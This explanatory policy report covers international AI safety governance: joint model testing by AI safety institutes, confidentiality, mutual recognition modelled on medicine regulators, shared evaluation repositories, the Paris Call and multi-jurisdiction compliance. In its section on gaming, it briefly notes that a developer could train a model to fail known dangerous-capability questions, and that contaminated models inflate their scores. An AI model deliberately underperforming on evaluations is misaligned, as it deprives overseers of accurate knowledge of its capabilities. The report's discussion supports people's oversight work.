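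| Third network exercise, July 2025 | The same nine members | Open and closed models | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyber tasks | Agent tests needed better methods before anyone could rely on the scores |

The first two network exercises used models that people could download. That made joint work easier, because every participant could run the same model without waiting for a developer's permission. An unreleased model is harder to share, because the developer has to trust each institute with it and agree on what happens to the results.

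In the second exercise, participants translated thousands of prompts and had both people and automated graders check the answers. A British or American team working alone would probably have struggled to judge replies in Telugu or Kiswahili, and could have missed safeguards that work well in English but poorly in other languages.

Joint testing continued after the Anglo-American reports of 2024, although the United States was not named as a participant in the two later network exercises. The American and British institutes also kept working with the same companies. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how both institutes had tried to break the safeguards on their products. This was closer to parallel work than to a single test with one public report. The two governments may have tested other models together since then. Because the American centre's model reports are on hold,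 a lack of published results would not show that joint testing had stopped.

AISI's account of the 2026 Seoul meeting describes demonstrations of testing tools and discussions about AI agents, but no new joint exercise. Members planned to work next on further good practice, especially for agents.

### The UK–Canada agreement

Britain and Canada have made more provision than the network for handling sensitive information. Under the partnership they renewed in October 2026, their institutes will regularly exchange technical information. The Cabinet Office says the two governments will also use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have long shared intelligence and have established ways to protect it.

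The arrangement separates routine technical exchange from sensitive reporting. For example, the two institutes could routinely discuss a new testing method, but a warning about a model's ability to attack a power grid might go through the protected channel. The announcement is a summary and does not include the text of an agreement. It does not define "sensitive" or explain when an institute would need a developer's consent.

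Five Eyes channels would also leave out six of the network's ten members. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, but the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea would need other arrangements to receive the same warning.

The two countries also plan to develop compatible standards so that others can recognise good security practices, but the announcement contains no promise to accept each other's test results.

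### The cost of confidentiality

Institutes have good reasons to keep much of what they learn confidential. A report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker, at least until the developer fixes the problem. Details of a model's design could help a competitor. Because access is voluntary, a company that expects an institute to publish every embarrassing result can also offer less access or none.

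Sharing between institutes may also discourage developers from disclosing problems, particularly when the EU is involved. A developer might show a weakness to the British institute because it only gives advice. The developer may be less willing if Britain can pass the result to the AI Office, whose colleagues in the Commission could use it in an investigation. Some companies may therefore prefer to deal with each institute separately, even though this creates more work for their staff.

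Suppose a developer gives the American centre a version of its model without safeguards, and the centre finds a serious weakness and tells the developer, which fixes it. To learn of the weakness, the British institute can ask the developer or the centre, or test the model itself. The developer may prefer not to disclose it, and the centre may need the developer's permission to share it. If the finding is classified, even that permission may not be enough. The British institute may then have to request access to the model and repeat much of the work.

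Some repeated testing is useful. The network's pilot showed that small differences in set-up affect results, so a second team may catch the first team's errors. Institutes may also care about different risks or languages. But asking a developer for the same background documents several times adds nothing to the science, so those documents are better candidates for sharing than the tests.

Repeated testing also creates a security risk that arguments for confidentiality often omit. Each additional test of a model without safeguards gives more people access to a dangerous system. Strict secrecy about results can therefore widen access to the model, because the developer might need to open that version to fewer institutes if they could safely share their findings.

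The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules that govern disclosure. An institute could publish the standard terms of its agreements, including who may receive a result and whether the developer can block publication, without revealing anything about a model. The American government could probably publish much of its framework too and keep the cyber tests in a classified annex, as the senators suggested. Other institutes would then at least know what they could request before asking a developer to start again. Publishing the findings, or putting them in a shared repository, would require a harder choice about which details are safe to release.

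## Does work done for one instrument count under another?

A developer can often reuse evidence across several instruments, but none of the bodies behind the four international instruments has to accept a filing or test made for another. Crosswalks show where some requirements match, but do not change a developer's obligations. Recognition with legal effect exists in a few narrow parts of AI law and in older industries, where regulators took many years to establish it.

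### Reuse, crosswalks and recognition

A developer might test whether its new model can find and exploit flaws in software. It can describe the test in its G7 report, include the results in its documents for the EU AI Office, and show them to the British institute. Reusing the evidence saves the developer from running the test three times, but each recipient can still find the test inadequate and ask for another.

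A crosswalk would show the company's staff where the test belongs on each form. It might match the G7 question on testing methods to a measure in the EU code of practice. Mutual recognition would go much further by requiring the AI Office to accept the British institute's test, within agreed limits.

Links between legal texts vary in strength. Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, sorted the links among 14 legal instruments surrounding the EU AI Act. Some laws refer directly to another law. Under others, a company that meets one rule is presumed, within limits, to comply with another. Others deal with the same subject without mentioning each other.

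Fabiano read each link from one law to the other, then reconstructed it from the second law's side, and found six wrong article numbers, three inaccurate descriptions of a link's legal character, and one link with two conflicting published descriptions. A company that relies on a crosswalk may therefore be relying on an error, and the authority it files with is unlikely to accept the crosswalk as an excuse.

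### How much of the G7 form EU work covers

The most relevant mapping for the G7 code comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, which compared version 2.0 of the G7 questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU code of practice in June 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter reported the results in September, in an article for the OECD that gives their own views, not the OECD's. They wrote that 80% of the questions refer to requirements covered by the EU rules, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment".

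The 58% is most naturally a share of the 80%, which makes it about 46% of the whole form (0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464).

| Relationship to the EU rules | Share of all G7 questions |
|---|---|
| Strong or partial alignment | About 46% |
| Same subject, but weaker alignment | About 34% |
| No corresponding EU requirement | 20% |

If CeSIA counted the form's 31 numbered questions, about 25 would touch on EU requirements and about 14 would align strongly or partly. Counting the follow-up questions separately would change those numbers. The published 46% combines strong and partial alignment, so a company may be able to answer a much smaller share of the questions by copying from its EU file.

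These percentages measure how much of the G7 form EU work covers. The share of EU requirements that a G7 report covers could be much smaller. Suppose the EU rules contained 200 requirements and each of the 25 relevant G7 questions matched a different one. A company with a complete G7 report would then have addressed an eighth of the EU requirements, perhaps only superficially. Ségerie and Salter therefore recommend reusing material from the EU file in the G7 report, but not the reverse. Companies still have to edit that material, because the G7 report is public and much of an EU file is confidential.

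*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether voluntary work could count under the EU code. It compares leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices with the safety and security measures in the code's third draft, so the matches need checking against the final version. A voluntary practice that resembles an EU measure also proves little about compliance until the company shows that it carried out the practice for the model in question.

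### Official crosswalks

Governments have produced crosswalks for other frameworks. In October 2023 NIST, the American standards body, and Singapore's digital regulator completed a crosswalk between NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. American and Japanese officials did the same in 2024 for Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, comparing key terms first and then the contents.

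A row in such a table might pair NIST's item on evaluating security and resilience with Singapore's security principle. A company that has documented its security tests for NIST's framework can then see where that documentation applies in Singapore's framework. The match has some authority because officials on both sides agreed to it. But the American, Singaporean and Japanese frameworks are all voluntary, so the match does not fulfil any legal duty.

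Unofficial crosswalks cover more binding law than official ones. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) covers the NIST framework, the AI Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 in an open, machine-readable table. A company could load the table into its compliance system and link each document to every requirement that document seems to support. However, the matches with the AI Act are the researchers' interpretation, which does not bind the Commission or a court.

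### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which means the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, whereas the G7 reporting framework has no outside check on whether an organisation does what it describes.

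*The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends that legislators refer to standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 in their laws instead of drafting everything themselves. Companies could then use similar compliance procedures in several countries, and each government could still allow for national differences.

EU law presumes that a company meets a requirement if it follows a harmonised European standard that covers the requirement and whose reference the EU has published. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself create this presumption. According to Danish Standards' *AI Governance and Standards Summit* (2025), European standard-setters work on the principle of "international first" and build on ISO and IEC work as much as possible, but only where it fits the AI Act's aims and covers the same type of risks.

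Certification is also limited by what the auditor examines. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that ISO 27001, an older information security standard, governs a company's processes, whereas AI rules must also address how a model behaves. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management standard. A certificate can show that a developer has a procedure for testing models before release, but not whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen. An AI safety institute could reasonably accept the certificate in place of some background documents and still want to test the model.

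### How medicine regulators learned to accept each other's inspections

American and European medicine regulators have dealt with a similar problem of repeated checks. Both inspect factories for good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on equipment, materials, testing and record-keeping. Unless each regulator accepts the other's inspections, a factory in Ireland that sells to both markets could face an Irish inspection and then an American one on the same points.

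The United States and the European Union signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered inspections of pharmaceutical manufacturing, but they never fully implemented that part. They amended it in 2017 after several pilot projects. The amended terms, published by the US Trade Representative in the *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, meet four conditions that recognition between AI authorities would probably also need to meet.

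Both sides recognise the same thing, an on-site factory inspection and the official documents it produces. The annex lists the products it covers and excludes some difficult ones, including human blood and tissues.

The two systems must be similar enough for an inspection under one to give the other side adequate information about whether a factory meets that side's rules, but their procedures need not be identical.

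Under the mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the US, each side assesses the other's authorities before relying on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to do this country by country, and the main provisions could not start until it had assessed at least eight European authorities. It reached that number by 1 November 2017, counting Britain, then still in the EU. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the FDA completed its assessment of Germany in June 2019 and of Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July.

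Under the agreement, each side must normally accept the official documents that a recognised authority issues about factories in its own territory. The authority has 30 days to send a requested document if the factory's products are already on sale. Once the FDA had recognised every EU country, European importers could also stop repeating tests on each batch of American medicines if the manufacturer had done them in the United States.

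Under the annex, accepting a document means only that an authority will "rely on the factual findings" in it. An American official accepts what Irish inspectors saw in the factory but still applies American law to those facts. Either side can reject a document for specific reasons, such as signs of a serious defect, or suspend its recognition of an authority. Both may also inspect a factory themselves, though they are supposed to do so only in exceptional cases.

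The last EU authority for human medicines was recognised 21 years after the first agreement. The arrangement still left out veterinary medicines, which the two sides added in 2023, starting with 16 EU countries. The FDA did not finish assessing the rest until 29 May 2026. Human vaccines are still outside the working arrangement. The two sides have gradually extended recognition to more authorities and products, rather than waiting until they agreed on all of them.

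### The four AI instruments against these conditions

None of the four AI instruments meets all of these conditions, although the institutes come closest.

| Instrument | Common object | Comparable standards | Trust in the assessor | Agreed consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | No company filing | Broad aims without a pass mark | Nobody assesses companies | None |
| G7 code | A yearly report on an organisation | Same questions, very different answers | OECD does not judge the content | A public listing |
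| Bletchley Process | A company's safety framework | Each company sets its own thresholds | No official checker | None |
| AI safety institutes | A test of a particular model | Shared guidance, but tests still differ | Working relationships, no formal approval of one another | None between institutes |

The OECD principles do not meet the first condition. Governments adhere to them and report on their national policies, so a developer has no proof of compliance to submit elsewhere. It can cite the principles in a policy document, but an authority that accepted this as proof would be relying on the company's description of itself.

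Under the G7 code, developers produce reports in a standard format, which the OECD publishes. OECD (2026) presents version 2.0 of the reporting framework as supporting "interoperability and consistency" because it aligns with other approaches to managing risk. This alignment concerns only the content of the reports. The OECD does not assess developers' answers, so a report contains no official judgement for a regulator to recognise.

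The answers are also hard to compare. *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of the measures companies report taking against AI risks, found that version 2.0 does not ask organisations which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could complete the form by describing its general process without naming any risks. The analysis recommends reporting against a fixed list of controls, such as the 72 subcategories in the NIST framework, and linking each control to a risk. For a regulator, such reports would be much closer to an inspection record, though someone would still have to verify them.

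The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are an identifiable type of document, and California now requires large developers to publish something similar. But companies set different thresholds for the same danger, and no official body assessed whether the frameworks met the Seoul commitments. If the EU accepted a framework merely because a company had published it after Seoul, it would be relying on the company's own assessment.

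Legal powers do not guarantee a regulator a shared standard. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, argues that the AI Office has to enforce its rules using definitions that the providers partly set and that are hard to compare. Two developers may disagree about what counts as a conclusive test, or when they have tested enough, and neither has to disclose that it made a choice. An authority elsewhere that accepted the result would also accept those choices, perhaps without seeing them.

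Institute tests most resemble factory inspections, since a government body examines a specific product. But developers may update a model several times a year, much faster than a factory changes, and a test result can depend on the model's version, safeguards and tools. Any arrangement for recognising results would therefore have to specify when a finding expires. The institutes have begun to make their methods more comparable through joint exercises and guidance, and Britain and Canada also want compatible security standards that others could recognise, but these steps don't oblige any institute to accept another's results.

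The institutes' different roles make trust harder. The British and American bodies do not regulate AI, while the EU AI Office can act against a company. The FDA and its European counterparts, by contrast, had the same basic job. The think tank interface noted that the American centre's stated mission included protecting American technologies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The centre may still test models well, but the AI Office would have an obvious reason to examine its independence before relying on its findings.

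The last condition is a problem because most institutes impose no requirements that a foreign test could satisfy. The British institute could skip testing a model that the Canadian one had already tested, but the developer would have had no duty to undergo the British test anyway. Recognition would matter more to a developer if the EU's AI Office accepted British or Canadian findings, because the office enforces legal obligations. That recognition would probably go only one way, since the British and Canadian institutes have no equivalent obligations to waive in return.

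### Equivalence clauses in AI law

A clause in California's SB 53 comes close to recognition, though it operates within one country. The statute requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.

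A developer that wants to use the federal route first declares this to the office. The state then treats it as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The federal rule can qualify without providing for any report to California. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates the Californian law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

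This clause meets the four conditions by keeping each one narrow. The object is an incident report, California judges whether the standards are equivalent, California relies on the federal government to run the system, and the consequence is written into the statute. The recognition is not mutual, because nothing obliges the federal government to accept a Californian filing. The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer could not use it to replace the safety framework that the same law requires. It also makes no provision for a foreign law, a G7 report or a test by the British institute.

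EU law has a similar shortcut for cybersecurity. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Fabiano calls this a "bounded" presumption and warns that other EU product laws use the same certification framework differently. A company therefore can't assume that its certificate has the same effect under every law, and it still has to meet the AI Act's other requirements, such as those on data and human oversight.

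Article 39 of the AI Act also allows foreign bodies to carry out official assessments of high-risk systems, if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the EU's requirements or an equivalent standard. This resembles the medicine model, in which a named assessor must be trusted before its work is accepted. But it matters only for high-risk systems that go through an outside assessment, such as some biometric systems, and does not let the AI Office delegate its supervision of general-purpose models.

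For those models, companies have more freedom over how they prove compliance. They may follow the EU code or use other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer could therefore offer the AI Office a British test result as part of its evidence. The office may find the result persuasive but has no duty to treat it as sufficient.

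### Common standards first, or narrow recognition?

Some researchers think governments need common standards before they can usefully accept one another's assessments. Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable label for AI systems, with comparable measures of bias, energy use and the origins of training data. Each country would keep its own legal limits but read the same label. The researchers suggest spreading the label through government purchasing, as the United States did with software bills of materials, which list the components in a program.

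Common measurement standards would let authorities know what they were accepting. If two institutes measure cyber ability with different tools and numbers of attempts, but each must accept the other's score, a model could get a better result simply because it went to the easier tester. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) includes early definitions and measurement standards among the lessons it draws from nanotechnology, telecommunications and other fields.

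But a standard for advanced models may be out of date by the time everyone accepts it. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that large companies can capture the standard-setting process or favour requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. Their label also leaves out most of what the AI safety institutes look for. A model could score highly on bias, energy use and data records and still be able to help with a cyberattack.

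Faveri and colleagues, in their article on pathways to interoperability, would start with less. They argue that rules need not be completely uniform, and propose crosswalks, provisions in trade agreements and trials in a few important sectors. They also cite an estimate from APEC, a group of Pacific economies, that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11–44% a year, although their argument for starting in small areas does not depend on it. The range is very wide and concerns interoperability in general, so it is little help in judging the value of recognising safety tests.

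The medicine agreement gives this approach better support. Regulators started with human medicines, added authorities in stages and kept the right to inspect for themselves. They also limited the duty to accept documents to factories in the issuing authority's own territory, which made it harder for a company to choose a lenient inspector abroad. But both sides already had detailed manufacturing rules and experienced inspectors. AI authorities have less to build on, so even a small agreement would need a standard for the item it covered.

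The factual record of a test may be the most practical thing for one body to start accepting from another. Suppose the British institute reports that a named version of a model, with its safeguards off and a specified set of tools, completed 12 of 20 cyber tasks. The AI Office could accept that finding and decide for itself whether the risk was tolerable under EU law. The two would need common rules for recording the test, but not the same threshold for danger. They would also need the developer's agreement, or a legal power, to share the record.

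## Is there a shared body of evidence that all of them can use?

An authority needs access to another's test records before it can accept them, but as of December 2026 institutes and regulators have no common store for such records. Several public collections of evidence about AI exist, many of them run by the OECD, but they mostly contain companies' accounts of themselves, news reports and researchers' conclusions from published work. In November 2026 a group of governments and companies promised, in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, to create a public repository for model evaluation findings. They do not appear to have said who will run it or when it will open.

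### The existing collections

Anyone can read or download the seven resources below free of charge. Their limits lie in what they contain.

| Resource | Who runs it | What it offers | Kind of evidence | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 report library | OECD | Organisations' answers to the G7 questionnaire | Company self-description | Checks on accuracy; most test scores |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Records of harmful or nearly harmful events | News reports | Events that no journalist covered; technical detail |
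| Common incident reporting framework (2025) | OECD | A template for reports | None of its own | A duty to file; a collection of filed reports |
| Catalogue of Tools and Metrics | OECD | Descriptions of tools for building and checking AI systems | Methods | Results for particular models |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio | An assessment of AI's capabilities, risks and safeguards | Synthesis of research | Full records of individual tests |
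| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, with UN support | Assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Synthesis of research | Power to test models or demand data |
| Open testing software | AI safety institutes | Code for running tests and logging the results | Methods; raw results for whoever runs a test | A central archive of results |

For example, a regulator can find a bias-measurement method in the tools catalogue without learning whether it works on the newest models or how any of them scored.

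### Incidents and hazards

In 2024 the OECD published definitions for governments to share. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting basic, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident.

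Suppose an AI agent at a water company sends a command to shut down a pumping station. The event is an incident if homes lose their water, and a hazard if an engineer cancels the command in time.

Authorities can learn a lot from near misses, but the word "plausibly" leaves room for disagreement about what counts as one. If one company logs every command that its engineers block and another logs only those that nearly caused damage, the second could look safer only because it reported less.

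The OECD's monitor applies this distinction to the news. Software gathers articles from around the world, groups those about the same event and classifies them. This helps spot broad trends, such as a rise in fraud with cloned voices, although the count may also rise because newspapers have become more interested. The monitor may miss an accident inside a company's own network, and news stories seldom identify the version of the model involved.

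In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, a template with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The items include the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the industry and the system's degree of autonomy. If regulators in Seoul and Brussels both used it, they could combine their records without converting one form into the other. But countries can adapt the template, and any duty to report has to come from their own laws.

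Governments have taken more interest in sharing incident reports during 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that this was one of the main AI subjects at the G7 summit in Évian. The G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI again on 20 October, and the French chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The statement favours existing bodies over new ones, and names the institutes' network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the G7 reporting framework and several standards organisations.

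Even the G7 divides the subject among four channels, which cover digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervision and foreign affairs. The ministers considered a high-level group to connect the channels but did not decide to create one.

### The two research syntheses

According to Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, more than 100 experts prepared the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, with support from over 30 countries and multilateral organisations. One of the report's conclusions is that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. Tiedrich explains that models can produce inflated scores and that test environments can differ from the places where people use the systems. A shared archive of such results would therefore contain misleading evidence, even if it were well organised.

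The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than government representatives and produce a yearly summary of research on non-military AI. Because every UN member had a vote on creating it, the panel may carry more weight in countries outside the OECD and the summits. But the panel and the Safety Report draw on much of the same published research, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent sets of tests would be.

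### Checking one company's claim

Suppose a developer tells the EU AI Office that its new model completed only 4 of 20 hacking tasks, and the Canadian institute wants to know whether this is true. The company's G7 report may describe its cyber testing, but the company writes that report too, so it wouldn't be independent evidence. The incidents monitor would help only if someone had already misused the model and the news had covered it. The Safety Report might show that comparable models do much better, which would make the score look suspicious but wouldn't disprove it.

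Open testing software comes closest to what the Canadians need. In 2024, the British institute released Inspect, a testing tool that anyone can use. It saves a log with the model's name, the settings, the answers and the scores. With the same tasks and access to the model, the Canadian institute could repeat the test. With the developer's original log, it could also see how the company arrived at 4 out of 20.

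But Inspect has no central archive, and its users decide whether to publish their logs. To see unpublished logs, the Canadian institute would have to ask the company or the AI Office, and the confidentiality rules that govern institutes' work could prevent either from sharing them.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call could make some of these records public. Participants agreed on it at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 50 people took part, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The full text has three main commitments and no deadlines or penalties (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

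Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". The framework will focus on dangerous misuse, especially for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from increasingly autonomous models, including loss of control. The signatories say the institutes' network could help make methods and results easier to compare.

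The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company keep its existing practices. Governments recognise that laws need to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage.

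The third covers information sharing and early warning. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and quickly sharing news of serious ones, but they agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Under the first commitment, signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create "a publicly accessible shared repository". The repository "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. The commitment goes further than the New Delhi Declaration, in which governments welcomed a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, because it includes findings.

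The declaration does not name a host for the repository, set a budget or define "non-sensitive", and it leaves unclear whether "our evaluations" means tests by governments, companies or both. Because the repository only "could" include results, the signatories might argue that a library of testing tools was enough to keep their promise.

### Who signed

Two governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists fewer states and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements.

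| Signatories | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

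Late endorsements would explain the three additional states but not why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, disappeared. Japan's position is particularly unclear. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the meeting online and called for international cooperation, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). However, a day after the Dutch list appeared, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi had not signed.

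The wording differs too. The Dutch version and the French one, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it.

The most important absences are clearer. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and Amazon and xAI are on neither list. Of the ten members of the institutes' network, only Canada and France appear on both lists, while Britain and Japan appear only on the Dutch one. The repository therefore has no promise of support from the EU as a body or from the American government, whose centre has access to many of the leading models before release.

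The French safety organisation CeSIA said the Paris call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. It is milder than the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of September 2026, which it cites. In that earlier document, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

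Other initiatives soon followed. By 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was urging states to create a global AI safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). After a meeting with King Charles III, the Ditchley Foundation drafted the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "human-centred" AI. Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing them in early December, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. These are separate from the Paris Call, whose signatories do not appear to have published a record format for the repository by then.

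### Two correct scores for one model

A standard format would have to record much more than a score. Suppose the British and Canadian institutes give the same model the same 20 hacking tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of solving any given task on each attempt.

The British team allows one attempt per task, so it should expect about 4 successes (20 × 0.2). The Canadian team allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the model has about an 89% chance of solving each task and the Canadian team should expect about 18 successes.

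Both results are correct and could be useful. A single attempt may be the better guide to an attack that defenders would notice and block, while ten attempts are closer to what a patient criminal could do. But someone who saw only the scores, 4 out of 20 and 18 out of 20, might conclude that the developer had made the model far more dangerous between the two tests.

Publishing the number of attempts would not be enough to convert one score into the other. If the model always solves the same four tasks and never the other 16, ten attempts will still produce a score of 4. A reader needs the result of every attempt to tell whether the model solves the same tasks each time.

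The two institutes might also have tested different versions of a model under the same name, because a developer can update a model without renaming it.

### What each record would need

A useful record would need at least the following information.

| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Model | The developer's exact version identifier and the date of testing; for downloadable models, a digital fingerprint calculated from the weights |
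| Safeguards | Which ones were on, reduced or removed |
| Tasks | The name and version of the test, and whether the developer could have seen the questions |
| Conditions | Instructions, tools, time, computing budget and number of attempts |
| Grading | Who or what judged the answers, and how often checks found errors |
| Result | The outcome of every attempt and a measure of uncertainty |
| Status | Who ran the test, who has repeated it, any corrections, and when it needs repeating |

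Inspect logs already contain much of this, so the signatories would not have to design a format from scratch. They would still need to agree on the parts that software cannot fill in, such as whether the developer had seen the questions.

Some of the information would be too sensitive to publish, so the repository would need different levels of access. For the hacking test, they might work like this:

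- The public could see which version the institute tested, for what kind of risk, under what general conditions and with what overall result.
- Institutes, regulators and approved researchers could see the detailed settings and the result of each attempt.
- A few named officials could see the tasks themselves and any working attack.

The Paris promise covers only non-sensitive findings in a public repository. Restricted access levels would require a further agreement on who approves users, who may pass a record on and when a developer can object. The governments would also have to decide who classifies findings, because a company that classified its own could label the embarrassing ones sensitive and publish only the rest.

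One partial remedy comes from medicine, where researchers publicly register clinical trials before they know the results. This makes it harder to hide a trial that went badly. An AI repository could list every test as it begins, even if the result later goes to a restricted access level. Outsiders would at least know that a result existed and whom to ask for it. For an unreleased model, the public entry might have to wait until launch.

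### Misuse, gaming and legal exposure

Restricted access limits the risk of misuse fairly well. A public entry can state that an institute got past a model's safeguards without explaining how. But a database of attack methods from several institutes would be very attractive to thieves. The repository could reduce that risk by leaving the most dangerous material with the institute that produced it and recording only where it is held.

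Gaming is harder to prevent. Models that have seen the questions in training get inflated scores, while in tests of dangerous abilities a developer could deflate the score by training a model to fail the known questions. Publishing benchmarking tools and red-teaming protocols, as the Paris Call suggests, would help institutes with small staffs but would also show developers what to prepare for.

Institutes could publish a sample of tasks and keep a second set private. They would have to replace the private tasks from time to time, because testing a model on a developer's servers can expose them to the developer.

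Companies also worry about legal exposure, because a developer that shares a bad result may be giving evidence to a regulator or to the lawyers of someone its model has harmed. Restricting who can see the records does not solve this problem, since one of the approved readers may be the authority that can impose a fine. Solving it would require a rule on how readers may use the records.

In American aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. An AI repository could give similar protection to prompt reports of newly discovered weaknesses. But if the protection were too broad, a company could avoid penalties by reporting a danger it had known about for months.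 The Paris Call mentions companies' need for legal certainty but does not address whether a court or regulator could use what they submit to the repository.

The signatories could avoid some of these difficulties by starting with models that anyone can download, as the institutes' network did in its first joint exercises. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both signed the Call, release such models. Institutes would still have to be careful about publishing weaknesses, because a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

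## What does a developer covered by several instruments have to do?

A developer has to send its evidence to each body separately until a shared store exists. For a large company, binding law sets most of the deadlines, and the voluntary instruments add a few documents of their own. Much of the content is the same, but the developer publishes it for some readers and sends it to others in confidence. The time limits for a first report after a serious accident range from 24 hours to 15 days.

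Suppose a Californian developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a general-purpose model on 1 March 2027. The developer trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the thresholds in EU and state law, and will sell it in the EU and throughout the United States. The developer has signed the EU code of practice and the Seoul commitments, reports under the G7 framework, and has testing agreements with the British and American institutes.

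Three state laws apply to this release. California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) is already in force. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) takes effect the same day as New York's law, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin in 2028.

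Another law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three laws as "a de facto national compliance standard". This is a fair description of what companies have to publish, because New York and Illinois repeat much of California's text. The laws differ more on incident deadlines, registration and audits.

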